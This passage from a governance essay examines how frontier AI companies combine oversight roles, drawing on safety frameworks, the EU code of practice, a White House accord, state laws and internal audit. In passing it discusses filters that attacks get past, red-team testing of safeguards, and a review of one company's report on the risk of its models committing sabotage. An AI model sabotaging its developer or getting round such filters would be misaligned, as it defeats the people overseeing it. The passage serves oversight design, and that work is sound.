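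In three of the four cases Anthropic changed the policy, and in the fourth it mainly changed its practice. The new rules may well be better, since hurried tests every three months were probably worse than careful ones every six. But the company that broke the rules also judged how much the breaches mattered and then rewrote the rules. Outsiders cannot tell whether the changes were sensible or merely convenient, and an independent reviewer's opinion would have helped them. Still, Anthropic deserves credit for looking for breaches and publishing the list.

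A later, more serious problem was an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report revealed the gap, according to a blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Because of the gap, which it had not noticed earlier, the company retrospectively raised its estimate of the risk that people with basic scientific training could use its models to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, though it still rated the risk as low.

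The safeguards themselves failed. A yearly check of procedure might have missed this completely, because staff could have written every report on time while a filter wasn't working. It is unknown whether a different officer would have found the gap sooner. No public evidence connects it to the officer's combined role, and a full-time officer relying on the same monitoring data might have missed it too.

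### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), staff test each advanced model and send their findings to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior people from across the company. The group considers whether the model has reached a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can examine the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

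Belgium's privacy regulator approved a similar split between advice and decision at Proximus. The weakness is that the chief executive can reject the advice. OpenAI's advisers can be overruled, whereas Anthropic's officer apparently has to agree to a release. OpenAI's board committee is therefore very important, because it may be the only body able to support the advisers.

That committee had a conflict of interest when OpenAI created it in May 2024, because its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, whose decisions it would oversee. In September 2024 the company turned it into an independent committee without him. It also announced that the committee and the full board could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. This is one of the few cases in which a leading AI company has publicly separated executive and oversight roles after combining them. OpenAI did so while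 keeping the same chief executive and products.

The *head of preparedness* leads the technical side of the framework. OpenAI's December 2025 advertisement for the post covered testing for dangerous abilities, analysing how people might misuse a model, and coordinating safeguards against these risks. So the person who organises the safeguards also organises the tests that show whether a model needs them, and their department benefits when its own results show that the safeguards are strong. The Safety Advisory Group can correct for this if it asks for independent opinions on the evidence, which the framework allows but doesn't require.

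David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when it needed to. Robinson's criticism carries weight because the writer of a safety report collects evidence from many teams and sees which ones are reluctant to provide it. But he criticized the culture as a whole, so his account doesn't show that a particular combined post was at fault. OpenAI's reply is also too general to show that its posts work well.

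### Outside assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 both companies began letting outsiders work inside them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes this as the first step of a plan he had proposed earlier that autumn, and notes that the White House accord on AI encouraged similar steps across the industry.

Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station permanently in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

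OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These assessors could fill the biggest gap in both companies' arrangements. They know how to judge a safety test, so they might have noticed that best-of-N was missing. They have no product to launch, and their published reports reach the public without passing through the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive. An engineer who doubts that a complaint will get a fair hearing could also talk to an assessor who understands the problem, although confidentiality rules may limit what the engineer can say.

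Outside assessors of AI companies have less power than bank examiners, who work for a public authority that can demand documents and order a bank to change. METR has access because Anthropic volunteered to give it, and the assessors at OpenAI can't insist on looking beyond the agreed scope. Several capable organisations could all report honestly and still miss a problem outside that scope. A requested delay in publication could also matter, because a warning about a new model is much less useful after millions of people have started using the model.

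Because METR works with both companies, its staff can recognise when one developer handles a danger better than the other, which no employee of either could do. But if METR's methods have a blind spot, it will affect both companies. OpenAI reduces this risk by using four organisations, provided that their scopes overlap enough for one to notice what another has missed.

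## What AI laws, commitments and proposals require to be kept separate

An AI company can change most of the arrangements it has chosen for itself. Few outside rules limit how it may combine oversight posts. The most detailed is a measure in a European code of practice that bars one combination and deliberately creates another.

### Four responsibilities in the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are large-scale dangers such as help with making biological weapons. The Act doesn't specify who inside the company should do this. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by independent experts led by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025), adds that detail. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act. Measure 8.1 divides the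 management of systemic risk into four responsibilities.

| Responsibility | Who holds it at a large company | Terms for a small company |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | One board member may hold most of it |
| Ownership | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the heads of research or product | No special terms |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run those activities | At least one executive, with no mention of the ban |
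| Assurance | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with help from outside auditors as appropriate | The board checks periodically, for example by approving the company's own assessment |

The code combines roles when it assigns ownership of risk. The head of research has to follow safety rules and also manages the risk assessments, the safeguards and the response to serious incidents. The advantage is that the head of research can delay a training run or move ten engineers onto a broken safeguard, while a separate safety chief would have to ask for both. A named owner also prevents confusion like that between the two co-heads at Credit Suisse. The disadvantage is that the person who manages the risk also gains from the launch.

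The code relies on the monitoring executive to correct for this. That person "must not also be responsible for" core activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development. In the biological-weapons case, the head of research could own the risk and argue that the late tests don't matter, but another executive with no model to release would have to examine that argument.

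The ban is based only on an executive's duties, whatever they stand to gain. A finance chief preparing a share sale has as much reason as the head of product to want a launch on time, but could still be the monitoring executive because finance doesn't create the danger. The same is true of a general counsel. A founder with a large shareholding but no research or product duties would also qualify.

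Monitoring also involves some self-review. The monitoring executive's job includes both "conducting risk assessments" and overseeing how they are conducted. If the executive's staff mistakenly counted 30 refusals as wrong answers, the executive would be badly placed to notice. Only the people who provide assurance would be likely to catch the error.

The code expects a separate party to hold the assurance job, but its only explicit ban on holding two posts applies to the monitoring executive. A company that named one person for both monitoring and assurance would struggle to explain how that person could give the board an opinion on their own monitoring. The code doesn't explicitly forbid this, whereas the Basel Committee bars one person from heading both compliance and internal audit at a bank. The code defines independence for external evaluators but not for internal auditors. An "independent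 external" evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and must be free to reach its own conclusions.

Measure 8.1 also does not specify reporting lines. The head of research and the monitoring executive will usually both report to the chief executive, who could settle a disagreement between them before the board hears of it. Banking supervisors want a risk chief to have direct access to the board and protection from dismissal, but the code gives the monitoring executive neither. It does require an executive to hold the role, which should help give it authority.

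The code handles time and expertise better than most rules about dual roles. Under Measure 8.2, the board and executives must ensure that people with risk responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a monitor who doubts a safety test may need to rerun it, and a rerun on a large model competes with research for the same machines. A company could meet the letter of Measure 8.1 by giving risk responsibilities to an executive who already has three other jobs, but it would then have to explain how the time that person had for them was appropriate to the risk.

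### How binding the measure is

A signatory that follows all four assignments is "presumed" to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. It may divide the work differently to suit its structure, but must then justify the arrangement. The code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. So an AI developer can lawfully let its head of research monitor the risks of its own research, provided it can persuade the EU's AI Office, which regulates these models, that the result is adequate.

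The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Measure 8.1. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance with the Act by other means.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine these developers for breaking the Act, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Holding two posts is not itself a breach, so a regulator would more likely use a dual role as evidence that a company had assessed its risks badly. The regulator can see how a company allocates these responsibilities because each signatory must describe this in its safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The public may see only a summary.

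Under the presumption, for example, neither of Anthropic's two known Responsible Scaling Officers could be the monitoring executive if their senior technical jobs count as responsibility for research. The company would have to give that role to someone else or show that its own arrangement works as well.

The lighter terms for small companies are harder to defend than they seem. They cover small and medium-sized enterprises and "small mid-caps", which in EU usage have fewer than 750 employees. A laboratory of 60 people can't easily spare an executive just to monitor the others, and the code apparently lets its head of research do the monitoring. But a small laboratory that rents enough computing power could train a model as dangerous as a large company's. The code partly allows for this, because the presumption holds only where the arrangement is appropriate to the risks from the company's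 models. It would be simpler to ask small developers to bring in an outsider to do the monitoring, as small organisations often do with data protection officers.

### The White House accord

In the United States, the nearest equivalent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

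*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent board committee should receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

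This closely follows the three lines model, with a board committee on top. It would give the board several sources of information, which the Credit Suisse board lacked when one committee of executives decided what to pass on. If the teams running a filter report that it works but the outside auditor reports that it failed in a third of trials, the directors can see the contradiction themselves.

The accord doesn't clearly require the internal checking team to be separate from the staff who run the controls. In Mascellino's summary, "independent" describes the outside auditor and the board committee, but not the internal team. The team and the control staff appear as separate sources of reports to the committee, which suggests that the drafters imagined two groups. But a company could still form the team from five engineers in the group that built its biological-weapons filter, who would then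 be reviewing their own group's work.

A different reading of the accord makes self-review more likely. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes the internal teams as addressing the risks that assessments identify. Repairing a filter, for example, is first-line work, while checking the repair is oversight. A team that does both will have to judge its own repair.

In early December the companies and the administration agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them, citing a White House statement.

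| Deadline | Commitment | What each company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Who is on it and whom it reports to |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor, the scope and the finishing date |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The contents and the later dates |
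| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How demanding the standards are |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether it meets by then, since the promise is only to aim for it |

The internal team's job is vaguer here than in September. "Monitor model safety" could mean testing models, which the developers' safety staff already do. A company could rename an existing safety team and meet the deadline without adding a check.

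The order of the dates creates another problem, because companies must hire their auditors by the end of December, a month before the minimum standards are due. A developer unsure what standard to set will naturally ask its new auditor. Suppose the auditor suggests that filters should block 95% of dangerous requests, and the company agrees. When the same auditor assesses in the spring whether the controls are adequate, it would have to criticise its own advice to conclude that 95% is too low. The accord has no equivalent of the waiting period for internal auditors.

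Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, raises this objection more generally. She argues that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, such as when an evaluator helped to design the controls under review. She wants evaluators to disclose their business relationships, publish their methods and face external quality checks. Her firm would probably benefit from such rules, and accreditation can exclude a capable newcomer as easily as a bad one. But the gap she describes is real, and the EU code's definition of an independent evaluator shows that a few lines could fill much of it.

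The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, but the signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

### State laws and a bill in the Senate

California's SB 53, a binding law that took effect in January 2026, sets few rules about who holds which oversight roles. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including its "internal governance practices", but the company chooses those practices. A framework that gave every safety decision to the head of research would comply, as long as the company disclosed this accurately.

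Publication is still useful because it makes a company's own promises of separation legally enforceable. If a framework promises that the risk chief will have no product duties, a company that gives the risk chief a product to run must change the framework and publish a justification within 30 days. Otherwise it breaks the law and may owe up to $1 million for each violation. The risk of penalties also gives lawyers a reason to advise companies against making such promises.

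SB 53 is more specific about complaints. Large developers must give staff who work on severe risks an anonymous way to report dangers, give whoever made the report monthly updates, and share the reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any officer or director the report accuses. This helps the engineer in the opening example only a little, because the exception doesn't cover managers below the rank of officer. If such a manager approved the exception the engineer is worried about, the law doesn't prevent that manager from also running the complaints system. The engineer can also go to the state's attorney general, and the law forbids the company from punishing them for it.

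New York came closer to regulating a post in June 2025, when its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that required large developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance with their safety protocols. That version didn't restrict what other jobs those people could hold, so a chief scientist would have been eligible. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law.

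The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, takes a different approach. It would make developers submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Because government testers have no post inside the company, this would avoid internal conflicts of interest on the questions the tests cover, though it wouldn't help an engineer whose complaint is about a release rule or a broken filter.

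### The case for internal audit

Both the EU code and the accord assume that someone inside the company can check the safety staff's work and report to the board. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed a team for this in a 2023 paper that later appeared as *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The team would be independent of senior management, report directly to the board and examine whether the company's risk management works.

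Schuett expected that internal auditors could find practices that don't work, such as a review that staff routinely skip. They could also give the board a more accurate picture of the risk than executives do, and be a contact point for whistleblowers. The engineer with the complaint could take it to internal audit, bypassing both the employee who granted the exception and that employee's boss.

An audit team can also do this without checking everything. Suppose a company ships 50 model updates a year and skips the required risk review for five of them. Auditors who examine 10 updates at random have a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five, and one is enough to start asking questions. If they examine 20, the chance is 93%.

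Schuett also describes the limits of audits. Each update in the sample takes engineers time to find records and explain decisions, so doubling the sample roughly doubles that work. Sampling is good at detecting a habit of skipping reviews but poor at detecting a rare failure. If the company skipped only one review in 50, a sample of ten would catch a skipped review about one time in five. For a danger as severe as a biological weapon, one missed review could be the one that matters, so auditors should check every release above some level of risk and sample only the rest.

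Senior management can also capture the audit team. Executives sometimes order auditors to change a finding, but a chief executive who sets the audit budget can influence findings without giving such orders. To prevent this, a board committee usually appoints the head of audit, sets their pay and approves the plan of work. This protection is weaker where the founders control the board, as they do at several technology companies. The experiment on risk management suggested that it also may not overcome auditors' reluctance to report breakdowns in work they helped with.

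The hardest limit to overcome at an AI company seems to be a shortage of skilled auditors. Schuett points out that the benefits of internal audit depend on people who can recognise an ineffective practice. A conventional auditor might never ask how testers counted refusals, and the people who would ask mostly work on the tests. If one of them moves to internal audit, the company may replace both the tests and the models before the 12-month wait ends.

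To reduce the problem, the audit team could borrow researchers for a few weeks at a time from parts of the company that had nothing to do with the test, or hire outside evaluators who report through the head of audit to the board. Desai similarly argues that outside firms need both technical evaluators who understand models and assurance professionals who know how to examine evidence and controls. She cites a new joint service from the American accountants' professional body and the company AIUC that combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

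Some developers will have to create an internal audit team anyway, because the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have one and gives newly listed companies a year to set it up. These teams usually audit financial records and the controls around them. The board could extend their work to safety, which would cost less than a separate team and give safety auditors a boss whose independence investors already care about. But the safety work could become a second job for accountants who have neither the time nor the training to do it.

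### Which combinations the rules reach

The table compares how the instruments treat the five kinds of combination. "Silent" means the instrument neither forbids nor expressly permits the combination, so a company may use it.

| Combination | EU code, Measure 8.1 | White House accord | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and a business role | Forbidden for the monitoring executive at large companies; required for the risk owner | Outside auditor and board committee must be independent; silent on executives | Silent |
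| Oversight and legal defence | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Two second-line posts, such as risk and compliance | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Second line and internal audit | Expects different holders, with no explicit ban | Expects separate teams, with no explicit ban | Silent |
| Writing the rules and judging compliance with them | Silent, though assurance to the board is a partial check | Silent, though the outside auditor is a partial check | Silent, except that a company need not share a complaint with the officer or director it accuses |

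None of these three instruments mentions one person holding two second-line posts, an omission that is easy to defend because those posts conflict least. It is more surprising that none mentions combining oversight with legal defence. Under Measure 8.1, a general counsel is an attractive choice for the monitoring executive because they are senior, already attend executive meetings and have no research duties. They would then assess whether a model was dangerous while preparing to defend the company against claims that it was. They might also have reason to hire the accord's outside auditor through the legal department and claim privilege over an unwelcome report, as Tenet did with its consultants' findings. Since 1998, the US health department's inspector general has advised hospitals against combining legal and compliance roles.

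## Testing a combined role inside an AI company

The rules for AI developers let companies decide whether to combine most oversight posts, so a board that wants to give one executive two jobs has to judge the arrangement itself. It can learn from banks, hospitals and privacy regulators, but only where an AI company works similarly.

### What carries over from other industries

AI companies face almost the same commercial pressure as Credit Suisse did. The bank's business side resisted asking Archegos for a larger deposit because it might lose the client, and a head of product with a launch date has a similar reason to resist another month of safety tests. Self-review is also common at AI companies. Schuett points out that the people who develop a model often evaluate it during training, and that they may unintentionally play down worrying results. A safety officer with one boss depends on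 that boss to pass on a warning, just as the bank's credit analysts depended on theirs.

Expertise is scarcer in AI safety than in hospital compliance, though. A hospital that takes compliance away from its general counsel can advertise for a compliance officer, but most people who could check an AI company's tests for biological-weapons risk may already work for its head of research. Separating the roles is therefore harder for an AI company, and the new officer may not be able to judge the evidence.

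A combined role also speeds up decisions, since one person with two posts can decide in an afternoon. But if that person misreads a rule, the mistake may affect several models before an auditor sees it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. At that pace, three releases could pass between yearly audits. Even a "rapid assurance" review, a quick, limited audit, takes six to eight weeks, or 38% to 51% of the gap between releases.

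Severe failures are rare, so a company gets little feedback on whether its oversight works. Suppose a developer has made 40 releases without a catastrophe. If each release had carried a 7% chance of one, the company would still have had about a one-in-twenty chance of that record, so the record can't rule out a risk that nobody would accept. NASA misread a similar record before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that foam insulation had struck shuttles over a period of 22 years and that managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. Three years without a disaster is similarly weak evidence that a chief scientist can safely hold two posts.

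The officer also has less outside support than a bank's risk chief, who can warn a reluctant chief executive that the supervisor will object. The bank supervisor has inspectors and decades of past cases to draw on. The European Commission has been able to fine the developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, and the White House accord relies on promises.

An AI company has reason to combine oversight posts because expertise is scarce and decisions must be made quickly. But feedback on those decisions is weak and the regulators are new, which favors keeping the posts separate. For everyday work, such as choosing which tests to improve, the reasons to combine seem stronger. A decision that could contribute to a mass-casualty attack needs a second judgement before the company acts, because the company can't count on learning from a mistake or on a regulator to catch one.

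### The argument from authority

Suppose a chief scientist also runs the company's safety policy, and a model in training starts giving detailed answers about how to make a pathogen more infectious. The chief scientist understands the result, knows which engineers to call and can have the run stopped within the hour. A separate safety officer would have to hear about the result and understand it, then persuade the chief scientist to act. Staff might also ignore an officer who had never trained a model.

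The Columbia disaster lends this argument some support. NASA safety staff attended the meetings about the foam strike during the shuttle's last flight but were largely silent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed this partly on their lack of independent resources. They could either approve the engineers' analysis without checking it or argue against people who almost always had more information. When a separate team of engineers asked for pictures of the damaged shuttle, managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that it was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. A chief scientist who wants more evidence can order another test without anyone's permission.

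But NASA had also given four roles to the head of the shuttle safety division at the Johnson Space Center, who represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at important points in the safety process. He organised a pre-launch safety review for headquarters while also advising the programme's safety manager, so he had to assess his own activities. The investigators called his post a single point of failure and thought the review "only marginally effective". He had no laboratory or budget of his own. The shuttle programme paid for the safety staff who checked it, and the programme decided how much of their work to buy.

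The investigators criticised the structure but did not show that this official personally missed the danger. Still, the case suggests that an officer's authority depends less on a title than on the power to order tests and refuse a launch, and on a budget that the people under review can't cut. A company can give a separate officer those powers and that budget.

The chief scientist can also keep the power to stop a run while someone else judges decisions to continue. NASA now works roughly this way. Under its governance handbook (NASA, 2023), a project's manager formally accepts a safety risk, but specialists known as technical authorities must agree that the risk is acceptable. If people could be hurt, those exposed must agree too. NASA appoints and funds the technical authorities separately from the projects they check.

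NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* trace this system to the Columbia investigators' recommendation that an independent body should control technical requirements and every waiver of them. One investigator said, in a transcript published by SpaceRef, that the shuttle programme should have to go to someone else so that it "is not deciding its own margins to operate". Similarly, managers in the US Navy's submarine safety programme could not adjust a requirement without approval from both the body that owned it and the body that checked compliance.

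In an AI company, the chief scientist could stop any training run or release on their own, but would need a separate officer's agreement to continue past a danger threshold or grant an exception. Invented probabilities illustrate why the officer's powers matter. Each row gives the chance that a dangerous run gets stopped.

| Who can act | Notices the danger | Decides the run should stop | Gets the run stopped | Overall |
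|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief scientist | 90% | 50% | 95% | 43% |
| Separate officer who can only advise | 60% | 90% | 50% | 27% |
| Separate officer whose agreement is required | 60% | 90% | 95% | 51% |

The chief scientist does better than an officer who can only advise, as the argument from authority predicts. But if the company keeps the chief scientist's power and also requires the officer's agreement, it stops 72% of dangerous runs, provided the two make mistakes independently. It would stop fewer if both relied on the same flawed test. The company would also stop more harmless runs. A chief executive may reasonably object to that, though a two-week delay does far less harm than a catastrophe.

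Requiring two people to agree isn't a complete solution, even at NASA, because the second signature can become a formality. In its notice of its safety advisers' 2025 report, NASA still listed technical authority among its biggest challenges. According to Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, the advisers wanted the specialists who hold that authority to have independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* reports that NASA's administrator also found the "most troubling" failures behind a mishap on a crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule in the agency's decision-making and leadership.

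An AI company's danger thresholds are often ambiguous, whereas NASA's specialists can often compare a part with a written requirement, such as the load it must bear. Whoever interprets the thresholds can decide whether the second signature is needed, so the officer who must provide that signature should also have a say in what the thresholds mean.

### Five questions to ask about a post

A board can test a proposed combination with five questions, each of which it can check against something concrete.

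1. **Does the person judge their own work?** Take the last ten exceptions and complaints, and count how many the same person would have both approved and reviewed.
2. **Whom do they defend, and who sets their pay?** Ask what the person would lose if a release slipped by three months, including any bonus or fall in the value of their shares.
3. **Do they have the hours?** Add up the work of both posts in the busiest month, because launches, inspections and complaints tend to arrive together.
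4. **Can they judge the evidence?** Give them an old test report with a known flaw, such as one that counts refusals as wrong answers, and see whether they find it.
5. **How many routes to the board remain?** Imagine a complaint about this person, and count who could take it to the board without permission from them or their boss.

The answers can't be combined into a single score. A company can hire a deputy to add hours or a consultant to add some expertise, but neither helps a person judge their own decision fairly. The board should also consider the most dangerous decision the role includes, since a combined role that works well for 50 routine approvals may fail on that decision.

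Outsiders can answer few of these questions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which bases its scores on published documents, gave Microsoft 0% both for naming people who can challenge management on risk and for having a central risk function. It gave 50% for internal audit, because Microsoft's framework mentions an independent audit team but doesn't make clear whether that team checks how well the risk controls work. Microsoft may have people who challenge management but not mention them in its published documents, so a regulator or investor would have to ask.

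### Four posts put to the test

Suppose an AI company has 1,500 employees and its best model is close to a danger threshold. Its head of internal audit reports to a board committee, and the other executives report to the chief executive. The company is considering four combined posts.

| | Chief scientist and safety-policy officer | Head of evaluations and head of safeguards | General counsel and safety-compliance lead | Head of internal audit and of safety compliance |
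|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges own work? | Yes, on research decisions and exceptions | Yes, on whether safeguards work | Sometimes, on promises they drafted | Yes, on the whole compliance programme |
| Defends whom? Who sets pay? | Research; chief executive | Their own safeguards; chief executive | The company; chief executive | The board, which also sets pay |
| Enough hours? | Doubtful | Not near a launch | Not during a big lawsuit | Perhaps, with a small programme |
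| Can judge the evidence? | Very well | Very well | Poorly, on model tests | Well on records, poorly on model tests |
| Routes to the board | The officer who might object to research now runs it | One person reports both the danger and the defence | Good access, but everything passes through a lawyer | One report where there could be two |

**The chief scientist** should not also be the safety-policy officer if the combined post includes granting exceptions and ruling on complaints. The holder would understand the evidence better than anyone, but would be judging research that they planned and want to continue. Direct access to the board wouldn't help much, because a chief scientist usually has it already. The cheapest safeguard that would make the combination acceptable is to require an outside reviewer's agreement before the company grants an exception or continues past a threshold, with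 the board settling any disagreement. If the company considers 12 such decisions a year and each takes the reviewer two days, the reviewer would work 24 days a year, which would cost much less than a full-time executive. The reviewer must already have security clearance and access to the model when a decision comes up, or the company will be tempted to go ahead without them.

With that change, the chief scientist can keep the rest of the job, such as drafting the policy, explaining it to staff and stopping runs. A separate officer would still be better, since an outsider who comes in for 24 days will miss much of what happens between visits.

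Putting one person in charge of both evaluations and safeguards is more reasonable, because the people who find a way round a filter are often the best people to repair it. That person might exaggerate how dangerous a model is, because that gives the safeguards team a reason to ask for more staff, but is more likely to be lenient when testing whether their own filters work.

Repeated testing makes that problem worse even if everyone is honest. Suppose the team tries 500 attacks on a filter and 100 get through. The engineers study those 100 and repair the filter. When the team reruns the same 500 attacks, only 10 get through, so the filter blocks 98%. Then someone outside the team writes 500 new attacks, and 90 get through. The filter blocks 82% of these, barely more than the 80% it blocked at first, because the engineers mostly fixed the examples they had seen.

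So this post is acceptable while the company develops a model, but its holder shouldn't give the final opinion before release unless an outside reviewer tests the model with attacks that the team has never seen. Schuett notes that some developers may already have a separate team do this, using prompts that the development team can't see. At a company of 1,500 people, the reviewer could be an employee from another department, which would avoid sharing dangerous prompts with an outside firm. The company would have to write new attacks regularly, because each set loses its value once the engineers have studied it.

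**The general counsel** is the worst choice for safety-compliance lead at a company of this size. A compliance lead should want the published safety framework to say that the company will test every new model for biological-weapons risks before release, because staff can follow that commitment and auditors can check it. A general counsel may prefer to promise tests "where appropriate", because a broken promise can bring a penalty in California. A general counsel in both roles would settle the wording alone, probably in favour of the vaguer version, and would also have trouble judging whether the tests were any good.

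A general counsel knows what the law requires and can make executives listen, which justifies putting the legal department in charge of filing deadlines and reports to regulators. For anything beyond that, the easiest safeguard to add is a second recipient for concerns, outside the legal department, who records the facts and sends them to the board. The company's internal audit team could do this with little more than training and a clear rule. An engineer's complaint could then reach directors without first becoming part of a lawyer's defence file.

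This safeguard would make the combination tolerable for a short time, while the company looks for a compliance lead. It would not remove the conflict, because the general counsel would still decide what compliance work to do and how hard to look for problems that nobody reports. If the company can afford a compliance lead who is not its lawyer, it should hire one.

The head of internal audit has the strongest reason to be loyal to the board, which sets this person's pay and can protect them from the chief executive. But if the audit chief also runs safety compliance, the board loses one of its two sources of information. In Schuett's account, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the audit chief tells it how far to trust that report. If one person ran both safety compliance and audit, nobody inside the company could credibly tell the directors that the compliance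 figures were unreliable.

Audit standards already require another source of assurance on safety compliance in this situation, such as an outside firm. That would remove most of the self-review, so the combination is acceptable for a limited time at a developer that has only just begun to build its oversight. Companies change such arrangements as they grow. Gomez and colleagues describe how Monzo, a British online bank, moved from a fully outsourced audit team in 2018 to a mix of internal and external staff, and then to a largely in-house team by 2024.

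The easiest safeguard to add is a trigger for splitting the post, because a temporary arrangement can become permanent if nobody has to decide to end it. Headcount, revenue or spending on computing power would be a better trigger than a danger threshold, because the audit chief can't easily reinterpret it. Tying the split to a danger threshold would give the company another reason not to admit that its model had crossed it. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave a similar reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Under the earlier version, declaring a higher level of danger could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. At 1,500 employees, the company considered here has probably already passed any sensible limit and should split the post now.

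### Comparing the safeguards

The five safeguards solve different problems, so the cheapest one on paper may be useless for a given post.

| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it leaves unsolved | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the board | A boss who holds back warnings | A holder who doesn't want to report their own mistake | A few hours of directors' time each quarter |
| Second recipient for concerns | Complaints about the holder | Problems that no employee notices or reports | Training, and time to investigate |
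| Board control of dismissal and pay | Fear of angering the chief executive | Self-review, lack of time and lack of skill | Some of the chief executive's control |
| Outside reviewer | Self-review and gaps in expertise | Anything outside the agreed scope | Fees, and the risk of leaks |
| Trigger for splitting the post | A stopgap that lasts too long | Harm before the trigger | Almost nothing until it applies, then a salary |

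Banking rules commonly protect a risk chief from pressure through direct access to the board and board control of pay. Neither protection is the first priority for these four posts. The chief scientist and general counsel already have influence, the audit chief already has the board's protection, and the head of evaluations mainly needs someone else to test the filters. Both protections become important once the company appoints a separate safety officer, who may have to refuse something that the chief scientist and chief executive both want. That officer's veto would be much weaker if the chief executive could dismiss them the next day.

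An outside reviewer addresses the most serious problems, but is also the easiest safeguard to weaken. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money, and a reviewer whom the chief scientist hires and pays would be in the same position. The board should choose the reviewer and control the fee. The reviewer also needs to see the evidence. Gomez and colleagues describe an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In that review, the evaluator METR relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence. Such a review can expose a weak argument but may miss a false statement. The employee-like access that Anthropic gave METR staff in October 2026 should help with this.

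A company with little money could begin by auditing how it makes decisions. Gomez and colleagues rate these audits as cheaper than testing models or security systems, and the findings stay accurate for longer because committees and reporting lines change more slowly than models do. An auditor could check in a few days whether the same person approved an exception and ruled on the complaint about it. But a company with good procedures can still have bad controls, which such an audit can miss. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had a risk register and written policies for handling incidents, yet it left known security holes unrepaired.

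Boards should also ask the five questions again when circumstances change. Gomez and colleagues suggest extra audits after a safety incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities, and either event can also change whether a combined post is acceptable. For example, the head of evaluations may have enough time for both jobs until a new model learns to get round the filters. Repairing them could then take up the whole week and leave nobody to run the tests.
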